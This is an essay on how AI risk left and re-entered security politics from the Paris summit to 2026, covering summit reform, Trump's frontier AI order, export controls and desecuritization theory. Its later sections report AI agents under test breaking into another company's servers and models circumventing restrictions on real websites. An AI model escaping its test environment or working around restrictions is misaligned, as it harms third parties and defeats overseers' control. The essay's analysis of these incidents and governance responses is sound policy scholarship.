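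The drift from Bletchley to New Delhi was foreseeable. In *The Future of the AI Summit Series*, Velasco, Martinet and colleagues (2025) warned that competing forums could cause political attention to fade and the summits to lose their focus. They wrote the memo before the Paris summit and posted it to a research archive in January 2026, a month before the New Delhi summit. The thirty authors include Bengio and researchers from Oxford, Google DeepMind and Chinese institutions, though not all of them endorse every recommendation.

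Their main proposal is to divide the summit in two:

- Track 1 would deal with the governance of the most capable AI systems. Its members would be countries with significant AI capabilities, and leading companies would take part, possibly as observers. The memo suggests sixteen possible members, including the United States, China, India, Britain and the European Union.
- Track 2 would deal with AI in the public interest. The host would set its agenda and invite a much wider group of countries.

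Any political declaration would concentrate on Track 1. Its members would agree on a multiyear plan, and the past, present and next hosts would coordinate the work. A small permanent staff would preserve some institutional memory. Between the annual summits, ministers and technical experts would meet to check progress on earlier promises.

These arrangements address a weakness that the Paris summit exposed. When each host chooses the agenda, a new host can drop a subject without having to argue that the danger has passed. Under the proposal, France could have held its sessions on jobs and culture without displacing the review of company safety frameworks, because another group would have been responsible for it.

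The drawback is that most of the countries that endorsed the New Delhi declaration would have no seat in Track 1, although an AI catastrophe could affect them too, while the companies that build the systems would take part. The memo argues that a smaller group would be better able to reach agreements, and suggests regular contact with the United Nations to give it more legitimacy. It also acknowledges that no structure can replace political will. A track on advanced AI would need both the United States and China, and Kratsios's speech suggests that the United States would resist anything resembling global governance.

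Switzerland will host the next summit in Geneva on June 21 and 22, 2027, sixteen months after New Delhi. The theme is "Bridging Innovation and Trust". The Swiss Federal Office of Communications' *Geneva AI Summit 2027* (2026) gives two priorities: seizing AI's opportunities and fostering its "trustworthy, responsible and safe use". These resemble the two tracks, but the announcement does not provide for a group on advanced AI with its own members and agenda.

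Swiss leaders have so far described concerns other than catastrophic risk. In New Delhi, President Guy Parmelin said the Geneva summit would focus on international law and urged smaller nations to organize to keep a few powers from controlling AI governance, according to BOOM's *Swiss President Announces Geneva As 2027 AI Impact Summit Host*. In July 2026, Albert Rösti, a member of the Swiss government, spoke for about forty countries at the United Nations dialogue that Kratsios had criticized. La Télé's *Sommet mondial de l'IA à Genève* (2026) reports that he named arbitrary surveillance, disinformation and weakened institutions as threats. As in Paris and New Delhi, the host largely chooses the agenda, and the organizers have left it open to new developments, so they could still add catastrophic risk.

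## Why did AI risk return to security politics in 2026?

In April 2026, the AI company Anthropic withheld its newest model from the public because the model was too good at hacking. By mid-June, Donald Trump had signed an order on the security of frontier AI, and his Commerce Department had used export controls to take two models offline worldwide. In July, AI models under test at OpenAI broke into another company's servers without a human attacker directing them. AI risk was back in security politics less than eighteen months after the Paris summit, but the American government acted on a narrower fear than that of 2023 and kept most of its new arrangements secret.

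### The model that Anthropic held back

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on April 7 and gave it only to selected organizations, through a program called Project Glasswing. The partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation, would use the model to secure important software. Anthropic (2026) said it had started the program because the model's capabilities "could reshape cybersecurity". In *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me*, the programmer Simon Willison (2026) wrote that the model had already found thousands of serious vulnerabilities, including some in every major operating system and web browser. The restriction would give the software industry time to prepare.

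Anthropic's warning about Mythos was more credible than the 2023 extinction statement because it described something a finished model could already do, and Anthropic gave up sales to act on it. JD Vance's suspicion of companies that ask for safety rules is still partly justified, since a company that calls its model dangerously capable is also advertising it. *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (June 2026), an outside review by the research group Epoch AI, supports part of Anthropic's claim. It found a real jump in the ability to exploit software flaws, about seven months ahead of the trend, though it was less clear how much the model helped in finding them.

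In Washington, the danger fitted a category that officials had never abandoned. CAISI, the former AI Safety Institute, was already responsible for testing for it, and made new testing agreements with developers in May. Some officials wanted broader oversight, which they publicly compared to an "FDA for AI", after the agency that approves medicines before companies can sell them, according to Tech Policy Press' *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order*.

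### The order of June 2

Trump was due to sign an executive order on May 21 but called off the signing hours beforehand. "I didn't like certain aspects of it," he told reporters, as quoted in SiliconANGLE's *Trump signs scaled-back version of AI executive order* (2026). David Sacks, by then no longer Trump's AI adviser, had reportedly raised concerns, according to *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), a briefing by the lobbying firm BGR. Trump signed the order in private on June 2.

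Accounts differ on how much weaker the signed version was. EDUCAUSE's *President Trump Signs Executive Order on AI Innovation and Cybersecurity* reports that the draft asked developers to submit models for review up to 90 days before release, and that the final order cut this to 30 after industry objected that the longer period would delay products. But *White House Releases Executive Order on AI* (Pompilio, 2026) carries an editor's note that the signed text is nearly identical to a draft leaked on May 22. Both can be right, because shortening the review period changes very few words. The change still matters, since leading developers were releasing models every few weeks or months, and a 90-day review could have lasted as long as the gap between one model and the next. The May draft had already ruled out mandatory licensing, so the "FDA for AI" was not lost between that draft and the signed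 order.

The arrangement for frontier models, set out in the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), works in four steps:

1. Security agencies develop classified tests of models' "advanced cyber capabilities" and set a threshold. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models are above it and so count as "covered frontier models".
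2. A developer may ask the government whether a model it is building qualifies.
3. If it does, the developer may give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to other trusted partners.
4. The developer and the government may together choose the trusted partners who get early access.

In the text, the 30 days come before the release to partners, though commentators often describe them as a period before public release. The public may therefore have to wait longer.

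Trump also told agencies to strengthen their own networks, help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities obtain better defenses, and prosecute people who use AI to break into computers. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) presents these measures as a balance between innovation and security. The Congressional Research Service saw them as continuing the government's mostly voluntary approach. It warned that participating developers might face more probing questions about how they build their models, and that attackers might target the sensitive details collected in federal systems.

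A comparison with the order that Trump revoked on his first day back in office shows how the government's approach had changed.

| | Biden's order, October 2023 | Trump's order, June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Models covered | Those above a published threshold of computing power | Those above a classified threshold of hacking ability |
| What developers do | They must report training plans and test results | They may offer early access |
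| Dangers considered | Weapons, cyberattacks and escape from human control | Cyberattacks |
| Who decides what is covered | The Secretary of Commerce | The director of the NSA |

Trump's order improves on Biden's in one respect, because it relies on a test of what a model can do, while Biden's relied on computing power, which is only a rough guide. But the test only measures hacking ability, so a model that is mediocre at hacking would fall outside the arrangement even if it could help someone design a pathogen.

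### Ninety minutes' notice

Ten days after Trump signed an order that ruled out licensing, his government stopped the distribution of two models. Protect Democracy's *Complaint* (2026) gives the fullest account, but it is one party's version, filed in a nonprofit's lawsuit against four federal agencies. On June 12, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, which administers export controls, gave Anthropic ninety minutes to comply with a directive. Anthropic suspended worldwide access to Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5, which it had launched for general use three days earlier. The bureau relied on an export-control power that nobody had previously used to control access to an AI model. Organizations that government agencies had designated as trusted partners were the first to regain access to Mythos 5, and the bureau lifted all the controls on June 30.

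The June directive is closer to emergency politics than anything governments did about AI in 2023. It took effect the day it was issued, while Biden's cloud rules relied on a declared emergency but still had to go through ordinary rulemaking. The ban on licensing in Trump's order did not prevent the directive, because the ban only limits what officials may do under the order's section on frontier models.

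The directive also suggests that regulation had not completely replaced AI as the danger in American policy. The government used an exceptional power on an American developer to hold back a model, rather than reserving such powers for fighting regulators. A year earlier, its advisers had called Biden's milder rules dangerous.

After June 12, the word "voluntary" was also harder to take at face value. Protect Democracy alleges that later that month OpenAI privately agreed to limit its most advanced models to partners vetted by the government. There is no evidence that officials threatened the company. But a developer deciding whether to cooperate knew what had just happened to Anthropic, and would have found it hard to refuse a government that could shut down a product in an afternoon.

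### Models that acted outside their tests

The July break-in at Hugging Face was a different kind of danger from the one in the June order. Press accounts cited by Protect Democracy called it the first cyberattack that AI systems had conceived and carried out themselves. The independent evaluators METR and Redwood Research found that about 700 AI agents had taken part. On August 26, OpenAI published a 37-page report in which it explained why its safeguards had failed and promised to isolate and monitor its tests better.

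More cases followed. The CBS News article *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*, published on September 10, described an incident at Anthropic as the fourth of its kind. In October, Anthropic reported in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* that its models had taken unintended actions on real websites, including some run by US government agencies. In most cases, the model had worked around a restriction instead of stopping. Anthropic called the impact minimal.

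These incidents weakened the main argument for ignoring loss of control, which was that nobody could demonstrate it. An AI system that leaves its test environment and attacks a third party does demonstrate it. The demonstration was limited because people could investigate afterwards and change the safeguards, whereas the scientists of 2023 feared a loss of control that nobody could reverse.

During the summer, leaders of AI laboratories called for the industry to slow down together. Ursula von der Leyen adopted their language in September, but Trump rejected it. In *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus (2026) pointed out that Trump was loudly opposing AI regulation on social media while his own officials were evaluating which models companies could release.

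On September 29, Trump brought AI company heads to the White House to sign a voluntary safety accord. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) lists the accord's main elements as internal controls, audits and board oversight. *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that the companies also promised to protect against unintended access to systems, and that Trump planned a ten-person board to oversee AI safety. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) sums up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves."

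The accord resembles the promises companies made in Seoul in 2024, which nobody reviewed in Paris, but it has had some follow-up. On December 3, the chairs of Trump's AI task force and the company leaders set deadlines for four central goals and gave the companies until the end of the month to hire outside auditors (Political Wire, *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines*, 2026). The White House was also considering whether to make the accord binding, according to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*.

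Governments disagreed about what the danger was. In the United Nations debate in July, Switzerland, speaking for a group of countries, raised concerns about surveillance and disinformation. Trump and Xi Jinping made some progress when they met in September, including a communication line for AI incidents. Yet The Star's *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety* (2026) reported in early October that Trump did not want to go further.

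An incident line is a familiar arrangement between governments that expect to remain rivals. It resembles détente because it lets the two governments manage a danger without settling who should lead in AI or how far either should go. It also implies that each might need to hear from the other in a crisis, which is hard to reconcile with treating AI purely as a race.

### Rules that the public cannot read

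Securitization gives governments a reason to withhold information, as with the testing framework that Trump ordered in June. Officials finished it by the August 1 deadline. This was weeks after AI agents had breached companies (Stanciuc, 2026, *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers*). But the White House would not disclose what was in the framework, who had seen it or when companies would use it (Constantin, 2026, *The White House says its AI framework is done*). An official admitted that it was unclassified but told reporters "that doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone".

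Some companies had already read the rules in a preview that largely left out developers of open-source models (Stan (2026), in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*). Vance had warned in Paris that large companies would use safety rules to protect their position, but mainly large companies could read his own administration's rules. More than two dozen organizations from the left and the right asked for the text (Gold (2026), in *Left-right coalition seeks release of White House AI framework*), which was still unpublished on September 10.

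The lawsuit has not produced the framework either. Protect Democracy requested it under the Freedom of Information Act and sued on September 1. In mid-September the government released 132 pages, nearly all of them blacked out. On October 30 it refused to release any of the 30 records it had found, 60 pages in total, according to the summary of its letter in Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026). The records include a seven-page document called "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models". The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reports that the government refused despite an agreement the two sides had reached in September.

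One of the exemptions the government claimed for the framework covers classified national security information, and officials wrote that disclosure could cause "grave damage to national security". But an official had called the framework unclassified in August. Either that official was mistaken, or somebody has since classified at least part of it.

Most of the records listed as withheld are messages telling AI laboratories which partners the government had cleared for early access to a model. The first dates from June 25, five weeks before the date on the framework. Officials were therefore deciding who could use a frontier model before they had finished writing the rules for those decisions.

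Some of this secrecy is reasonable. Publishing the hacking tests could help a developer stay just below the threshold, and attackers would learn from a list of trusted partners which organizations had the most powerful tools. Protect Democracy accepts the first point. It asked for the framework's text, the terms of participation, the participants' names, and the criteria for granting access, but not for the classified tests or thresholds. The European Union has published its code of practice, which covers similar issues and more dangers.

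The secrecy has already affected decisions that belong to normal politics. In July, the White House launched GOLD EAGLE, the clearinghouse for software flaws that Trump had ordered in June. It depends on a law that protects companies from liability when they share information about cyber threats. This protection was due to expire on September 30, and a senior official admitted that the effort was "fundamentally challenged" without it. Congress had to decide whether to extend the protection without having seen the program's terms.

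Secrecy also hampers safety research. OpenAI and the outside evaluators published detailed accounts of the Hugging Face incident within about six weeks, but researchers working on the same failure cannot find out whether the government tests for it. In *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety*, the Federation of American Scientists (2026) argued that people should not accept high-stakes AI outputs purely on faith in institutions, yet the public has to take secret tests on that kind of faith.

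Control over testing has also moved closer to the president. In November, the Associated Press reported that staff at CAISI, by then renamed again, were answering informally to a White House office, which raised concerns about the center's independence (*Staff at U.S. center for AI safety*, PBS News, 2026). This shift fits Wæver's view that security thinking favors a centralized state.

The new Congress may change this. Democrats won both houses in November and take control in January 2027. The law firm WilmerHale, in *The 2026 Midterms and AI*, expects AI to top the agenda, with hearings and subpoenas. A subpoena might obtain what the lawsuit has not. Passing new legislation would be harder because Trump could veto it.

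### Which fear came back?

Trump's order deals with the fear of hackers. He wrote that advanced AI raises "new national security considerations", and he wanted to protect government networks, critical infrastructure and American intellectual property from criminals and foreign thieves. The order does not mention biological weapons or loss of human control, and it never uses the word "safety". The Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *Trump EO Starts the Next Phase of AI Cybersecurity Policy* likewise describes an administration that governs AI mainly through cybersecurity, national security and related policy. The order may have left out biological weapons because the AI Action Plan had already proposed screening orders of synthetic DNA. Federal policy addressed loss of control only through research.

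AI risk returned to federal policy as a computer security problem. In the September accord, the companies promised to prevent "unintended" access to systems, which fairly describes what OpenAI's models had done in July. This is an improvement on the Paris statement, which did not mention the danger. But the accord covers only one way in which people might lose control of AI, and it would not cover a system that deceived its developers without breaking into anything.

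Official language changed more than official policy. Trump told agencies to say "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence", and CAISI became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. In the debate over existential risk, superintelligence means a system far more capable than any human, and people usually use the word as a warning. Once it covers every AI product that a government office buys, officials could use it without raising that fear.

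Fear for humanity did return, but mostly among the people who build AI systems. On November 30, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed that laboratories agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability, and pass each limit only after showing adequate safeguards. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, they said they would rather never build superintelligence than surrender human control. The same day, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the company had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment (making a model behave as its developers intend).

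As in 2023, these proposals treat AI itself as the threat and human control of the future as what needs protection. The remedies are more specific than a "global priority". OpenAI's limits resemble the thresholds that companies accepted in Seoul, except that laboratories would share them. So far the practical effect is small. Forecasters at the AI Futures Project estimated in *Reacting to Dario's 'We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2'* that Anthropic's delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days. Amodei also said that no incident had prompted the delay, so it is weak evidence that the summer's events had frightened the company.

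The American government has accepted that frontier models can endanger its computer systems, and for that reason it has gone further than Biden did. It has not accepted the securitizing moves that Altman, Brockman and Amodei were making. National security again proved a more durable reason for action than the survival of humanity, as one would expect from Nathan Sears's argument about great powers.

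### Was it a new threat?

AI risk was back in security politics sixteen months after Paris, which suggests that nobody had found the political solution that rearticulation requires.

A defender of the Paris approach could answer that this was a different threat. In February 2025, no model could hack as well as Mythos, and no AI system had attacked a company on its own initiative, so the Paris settlement could not have covered these dangers. Similarly, a new dispute between Denmark and Germany over wind farms in the North Sea would not mean that the 1920 referendum had failed to settle their border.

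This reply has some support. The jump Epoch AI found was ahead of the trend, so even well-informed officials might have expected more time. A government can also reasonably respond more strongly to a demonstrated ability than to a forecast.

But the forecast was about these same dangers. The Bletchley Declaration had covered both cyberattacks and loss of control, and the administration's own AI Action Plan had covered cyberattacks. In 2026, new evidence emerged about a danger that governments had already recognized. The wind farm comparison doesn't fit because Danish and German negotiators had not discussed wind farms in 1920, whereas governments had discussed these AI dangers, promised to settle the matter at their next meeting and then dropped it from the agenda.

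Governments had begun joint work on thresholds in Seoul, then left them out of the Paris statement. In June 2026, Trump gave American agencies 60 days to set one in secret. It would cover only hacking, and a model that might exceed it already existed. Continuing the joint work might not have produced an agreement, but it would at least have given the agencies a starting point and other governments a say in it.

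The return is therefore strong evidence against rearticulation, but the alternative it supports differs across parts of AI risk. Misuse in cyberattacks had never left American security politics, so its "return" was an escalation. Loss of control had nearly disappeared from federal policy, and it took a series of incidents to bring part of it back, which fits the earlier finding of partial silencing. The larger dispute over whether AI might cause a catastrophe fits stabilization in the looser sense, because it stayed in the background with its main positions unchanged until the evidence changed and the laboratories and some European leaders resumed it.

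The reply would be stronger if governments had explained in 2025 why they considered the danger remote and what evidence would change their minds. They could then have treated Mythos as that kind of evidence. The AI Action Plan came closest, but it did not say what officials should do if a model failed the tests it recommended. When a model alarmed the Commerce Department in June 2026, the department resorted to a power designed to control exports.

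## Was the change deliberate, or did it come from neglect?

French officials were arguing for less attention to extreme AI risks almost a year before the Paris summit, so in France the change was largely deliberate. The Trump administration set out to remove regulation, and in doing so also dropped concern about losing control of AI. The European Commission mainly wanted faster growth and did not change its rules on catastrophic risk. Neglect explains less of the change, but it may explain why governments did not continue the work on risk thresholds that they had begun in Seoul.

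### Fading away or active moves

Bourbeau and Vuori write in *Security, Resilience, and Desecuritization* that some scholars think issues fade from security politics on their own, while others think political actors have to push them out.

Andreas Behnke defended fading in *No way out* (2006). He argued, as Hansen later did, that declaring a threat over keeps it within security politics because people then dispute the declaration. He concluded that an issue leaves security politics only "through a lack of speech".

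In *The Queen's Speech*, Donnelly quotes this argument and disputes it. She replies that if people merely stop talking about a threat, they have no other way of talking about the subject, and the old security language may carry on. She studied Queen Elizabeth II's visit to Ireland in 2011, the first by a British monarch in a hundred years. The hosts and guests carefully planned where the Queen went and what she wore, and she spoke some Irish at Dublin Castle. Donnelly counts these gestures as desecuritizing moves. They seem to escape Behnke's objection, because speaking Irish does not announce that a threat has ended, so there is no claim to dispute.

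Jaap de Wilde describes less friendly ways to desecuritize an issue. People can "acquiesce in, evade, circumvent or indirectly oppose" attempts to securitize it, or they can emphasize a competing threat. Direct opposition tends to have the reverse effect, because a public quarrel attracts the media. In Paris, the organizers evaded the subject by keeping the safety report out of the main program, while JD Vance attacked it openly and so gave newspapers a reason to write about it. De Wilde also accepts that priorities can shift without anyone trying to change them, so he does not belong wholly to either camp.

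Bourbeau and Vuori argue that desecuritization can begin before an issue has been securitized, although most writers assume it comes afterward. Actors can work to keep an issue off the security agenda while others are still trying to put it there. This fits AI risk, which governments had only partly securitized before Paris.

A third possibility is that officials pursue another aim and an issue loses priority as a side effect. A finance ministry that cuts every department's budget may close a flood-warning office without forming any view about floods. Each explanation would leave different evidence.

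| Explanation | Evidence it would leave | Evidence against it |
|---|---|---|
| Deliberate change | Earlier arguments against the fear, instructions to planners, passages struck from drafts | Officials kept measures against the danger that they could easily have dropped |
| Side effect of another aim | Reasons that concern growth, independence or trade, and cuts where safety rules got in the way | Officials attacked the fear where doing so served no other purpose |
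| Neglect | Missed deadlines, lapsed promises, nobody in charge and no stated reasons | Long planning or sustained argument |

A deliberate change can be hard to tell from a side effect, since an official may drop a subject on purpose because it discourages investors. The change was deliberate if someone considered the risk itself and chose to give it less attention, whatever the motive, and a side effect if nobody considered the risk when making the decision.

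Neglect would not excuse the governments. *Reconstructing desecuritisation* stresses that people are responsible for taking issues out of security politics as well as for putting them in. The governments had also been reminded of the risks, because the scientific report they commissioned at Bletchley appeared less than two weeks before the Paris summit.

### A French position older than Trump's return

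France changed its mind about regulating frontier AI well before the summit. Kraus recalls that France had proposed extending the EU's AI Act to general-purpose models. About eighteen months later, in late 2023, it joined Germany and Italy in opposing such rules. In a joint paper, the three governments argued for voluntary self-regulation so that European companies could establish themselves in "the global race of AI". France endorsed the Bletchley Declaration around the same time.

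Kraus connects this reversal with Mistral, a French AI company that raised €105 million in June 2023. One of its co-founders, Cédric O, had been Emmanuel Macron's secretary of state for digital affairs and was a founding member of his party. O warned that the AI Act "could kill Mistral" if compliance cost too much. The connection is plausible but circumstantial, since Kraus offers no direct evidence that O changed the government's position, and Macron had courted startups since his election in 2017.

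The best evidence of French thinking is *AI: Our Ambition for France*, which a government-appointed commission published in March 2024. The economist Philippe Aghion co-chaired the commission with Anne Bouverot, who later organized the summit. The commission called one part of the report "Dedemonizing AI, without idealizing it". It answered the question of whether people should be afraid of AI with "No, but as with any tool, we must be vigilant". It recalled past fears that fast trains would blind their passengers, but conceded that railways had caused serious accidents and that governments had needed to respond.

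The commissioners argued that generative AI made weapons no easier to produce than an online search did, citing a study by RAND, an American research organization. They saw no sign that AI would permanently favor cybercriminals over defenders. They wrote that existential threats were "still hypothetical and may never materialize" and could not be "the alpha and omega" of French policy. They still thought these threats called for vigilance, and wanted France to be able to evaluate the most advanced systems itself.

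The commissioners had considered existential risk and decided that it should not lead policy. They wrote out their reasons for ranking it low, which people who neglect a danger do not usually do. They may not have looked at it very closely, though. They describe the extinction statement of May 2023, but their footnote cites the Future of Life Institute's letter calling for a pause, a different text published two months earlier.

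The commission also knew that the public was more worried than its members were. A poll in its report found that 68 percent of French people thought AI development should pause. The commission recommended public debates, training and "AI cafés" where people could try the technology. Bouverot later gave deputies the same argument, that familiarity reduces fear. This is probably true of fears about chatbots at work, but trying a chatbot doesn't show people whether a future system might escape control.

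### What the summit took from the commission

The commission's boldest proposal, a World AI Organization, would have strengthened control of AI. The commission wanted the French summit to lay the foundations for this body, in which governments would share power with researchers, companies and civil society. The organization would set binding standards for AI systems and for auditing them. It would also review the science of AI, as the UN's climate panel does for climate change. The commission also proposed a €500 million-a-year international fund for public-interest AI.

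The proposed fund survived in some form. At the parliamentary hearing before the summit, the committee's chair said that Bouverot had recently spoken of a public-interest foundation with €2.5 billion over five years, the same annual sum as in the proposal. The summit launched that foundation, Current AI, with an initial €400 million to pay for projects. The summit did not create the proposed organization with binding powers, which could have constrained developers.

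France's planners may have stopped wanting the organization, or concluded that other governments would never agree to it. The commission's report alone is not enough to determine which, and the answer matters for judging their intentions. They had at least started out wanting AI to be controlled, through rules that covered many kinds of harm and did not come from Washington or London.

In *France's AI Summit Is a Chance to Reshape Global Narratives on AI*, Pouget (2024) explains why the source of the rules mattered. He wrote the commentary for the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank, more than three months before Donald Trump's election. He observed that France had by then given lower priority to the dangers discussed at Bletchley. He thought its emphasis on openness and innovation was at least partly meant to oppose the "securitization of the space" by the United States and Britain.

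According to Pouget, the commission suspected that governments and companies were using talk of risk to justify barriers that would protect the leading firms, most of them American. Its example was Joe Biden's reporting rule for cloud providers, which it called an attempt to slow foreign AI development, make economic espionage easier and reinforce American domination. Pouget notes that the commission did not seem to give much weight to the reporting duties Biden placed on American developers.

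The French commission's suspicion that safety was being used for commercial advantage had some basis, since the cloud rule did single out foreigners and would have given Washington information about them. But Biden asked American companies for much more detail, which is hard to reconcile with a plan to protect them. Vance voiced a similar suspicion in Paris about large companies that ask for safety rules, although he promised to preserve the American dominance that worried the commission.

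Pouget describes the French position as long-standing. Macron had promoted openness in AI since at least 2018, and he wanted Europe to follow a "third way" between the United States and China. France also had an interest in the outcome, because Mistral, a French company valued at $2 billion, relied on open models. Pouget warned that other countries would need convincing that France was not simply protecting its own future champions.

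He also advised France to offer its own way of dealing with the risks rather than deny them or go back on earlier agreements. France had heard similar advice at home from Institut Montaigne, a Paris think tank, whose *Pour une Autorité française de l'IA* (2024) called for a national AI authority two months before the commission's report. The government therefore had alternatives to silence about catastrophic risk when it planned the summit.

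### The organizers' own account

Bouverot told the deputies that Macron had decided on a summit more than a year earlier, after Bletchley. In the Assemblée nationale record, she describes a clear economic aim, to put France and Europe on the world map of AI. She also wanted to make the subject more concrete with examples from health, industry, climate and education. She did not say the organizers wanted to end discussion of catastrophic risk, although a program built around useful applications would leave little room for it.

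One deputy asked whether a session on "efficient" AI governance echoed the new government efficiency department that Trump had put Elon Musk in charge of. Bouverot answered that the organizers had chosen the session titles well before the previous two weeks, and not for political reasons. Her reply also makes it unlikely that DeepSeek influenced the titles, because another deputy had just said that the Chinese company's cheap new model had arrived two weeks before the hearing. DeepSeek may have made the speeches more urgent, but the outline of the event predated the model.

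Siméon Campos and Chloé Touzet used a harsher phrase in their RUSI commentary, writing that the summit played down "exaggerated anxieties" about AI risk. They do not say whose words these were, so the phrase is weak evidence of any one official's intentions. The banners contrasting science with science fiction are stronger evidence, because the organizers chose the slogan and hung it in the main hall.

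This evidence shows that France deliberately gave existential risk a lower priority. The French position was consistent from the joint paper of 2023 to the opening of the summit, and one person helped lead both the commission and the summit. Displacement also seems to have played a part, since the motive was mainly economic and partly about independence from the United States. But it doesn't fully explain the change, because the commissioners had considered the risk and ranked it low.

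The case that the change was deliberate is weaker for the promises companies made in Seoul. A government that had always meant to drop them had no reason to advertise a review of them in its press kit. Either somebody decided late to cancel the review, or nobody took charge of organizing it.

### What the Trump administration wanted

American officials said openly that they wanted dominance in AI. It is harder to tell whether they meant to get rid of the fear of catastrophe or only the regulation that came with it.

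Kraus suggests several motives that have little to do with how dangerous AI is. One is resentment of foreign rules for American technology companies. Days after his inauguration, Trump called European fines on Apple, Google and Meta "a form of taxation". The next month he ordered plans for tariffs and other measures against countries whose digital taxes or rules harmed American firms. His administration later lobbied against implementing the EU's AI Act.

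Another motive is Trump's distrust of international agreements in general. In his first term he left, or moved to leave, the Paris climate agreement, the Iran nuclear deal and the World Health Organization. He would probably have disliked a series of summits on shared AI rules even if extinction had never been discussed at them.

Competition with China is a third possible explanation. When DeepSeek's model caused record losses in the shares of the chipmaker Nvidia, an influential Trump donor called the model "AI's Sputnik moment", after the Soviet satellite that shocked the United States in 1957. The comparison suited people who wanted to build faster, but it came a few days after Trump revoked Biden's order, so it cannot explain the revocation.

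Officials chose to keep working on the AI risks that fitted existing ideas of national security. The administration told CAISI to test models for help with biological weapons, and proposed screening orders for synthetic DNA. These actions are a better guide to its intentions than its slogans. Officials would hardly have taken them if they had forgotten about catastrophic risks or wanted to bury them all.

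Loss of control disappeared from official definitions when Trump revoked Biden's order, which looks like a side effect of undoing a predecessor's work. But Vance deliberately mocked people who raised the danger, calling their concern "hand-wringing", and the later instruction to concentrate on "demonstrable" risks was also a choice. That instruction may have had an innocent purpose, since testers need something to measure.

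### David Sacks and the postponed order

The clearest report of particular people changing a decision concerns the frontier AI order that Trump put off signing in May 2026. Mitchell (2026), in *Trump Signs Scaled-Back Executive Order on Preventing AI Cyber Threats*, says Trump reportedly changed his mind after calls from his former AI adviser David Sacks and other technology industry leaders.

If this is right, a few people with access to the president delayed a security measure that his own staff had prepared. That would fit de Wilde's idea of indirect opposition, because the callers did not need to argue in public that the danger was small. But Mitchell does not name the other callers or report what they said. They may have accepted that Mythos was dangerous and objected only to how long a government review would take.

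Industry could weaken and delay a measure, but it could not keep AI out of security politics once officials were frightened. The June order and the restrictions on Anthropic's models soon followed. The calls are not evidence of who decided what in early 2025.

### Competitiveness and pressure in Brussels

European officials feared that caution would leave them further behind. Kraus cites an estimate by the research group Epoch AI that in 2025 the United States had about 75 percent of the world's AI supercomputer performance and China 15 percent, leaving about 10 percent for everyone else. At the Munich Security Conference that February, the president of the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, noted European concern that "their regulatory approach might leave them further and further behind". Within months, Sweden's prime minister called for a pause in the rollout of the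 AI Act.

These complaints explain why the Commission promised less red tape and later postponed the high-risk rules, but they do not show that anyone there had decided to stop worrying about catastrophe. The Commission left the duties on frontier models in place, even though it had a convenient opportunity to postpone them when it proposed the other delays. Displacement explains the change in European law better than a deliberate campaign against the fear of catastrophe does.

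Ursula von der Leyen or her speechwriters must have chosen to replace her 2023 warning with the assurance she gave in Paris. She had good reason to sound confident before an audience of investors and heads of state. She spoke of the dangers again in September 2026, which suggests that she had adapted her Paris speech to the occasion rather than rejected the warning.

American pressure is harder to trace. Washington could apply it through tariffs and other means, and Kraus thinks foreign leaders who wanted to calm relations with Trump may have hesitated to press for AI policies he disliked. But if American pressure had decided the outcome, the Commission would most likely have weakened the duties on general-purpose models, because most leading developers outside China are American. Instead, it delayed rules that also burdened European firms. Complaints from within Europe fit that choice better.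 American officials may still have influenced the tone of speeches, or sought larger concessions and failed to get them.

The timing also means that Trump's election can explain only part of the change. Kraus points out that France was questioning the proposed AI Liability Directive well before Trump was elected. Trump's return made it easier for European leaders to do some things they already wanted to do.

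### The case for drift

Kraus names four main forces behind the wider change: the Trump administration, geopolitical competition, pressure from industry, and AI's growing record of success. He considers the administration the most important but does not think it could have caused the change alone, citing France as his main counterexample.

His last cause does not require anyone to have planned the change. By the summer of 2025, AI companies were earning billions of dollars, and studies had found that their products raised productivity. Armies had noticed the benefits too. Ukraine claimed that a fleet of AI-assisted drones worth less than $250,000 had done $7 billion of damage to Russian military aircraft in a single operation. None of this showed that advanced AI was safer than people had feared in 2023, but it made caution less attractive, because a government that slowed down would give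 up benefits it could now see.

Investment worked the same way. Campos and Touzet describe early 2025 as the start of an international race, in which the Bank of China offered $137 billion for AI infrastructure within weeks of the American Stargate announcement. A president who wants part of that money for his country has a reason to talk about electricity and building sites, and he may leave out the risk of catastrophe without deciding that it is unimportant.

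The polls do not show that the public stopped worrying about AI, which weakens the case that the change came from fading public attention. Kraus cites Ipsos polling in which optimism about the net benefits of AI products rose between 2022 and 2024, by ten percentage points in France and Germany and four in the United States. But these questions were about products, and someone can enjoy a translation app while fearing what a much more capable system might do. Kraus also notes that other American polls still found a good deal of concern. Leaders may have stopped hearing that concern because they spent more time with investors.

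The Munich conference is a clearer case of neglect. In 2024, leading AI companies signed an accord there to limit the use of AI to deceive voters. It expired at the end of the year, so it could lapse without anyone arguing that fake videos no longer threatened elections. The 2025 conference made no attempt to replace it, and the people who might have renewed it were discussing something else.

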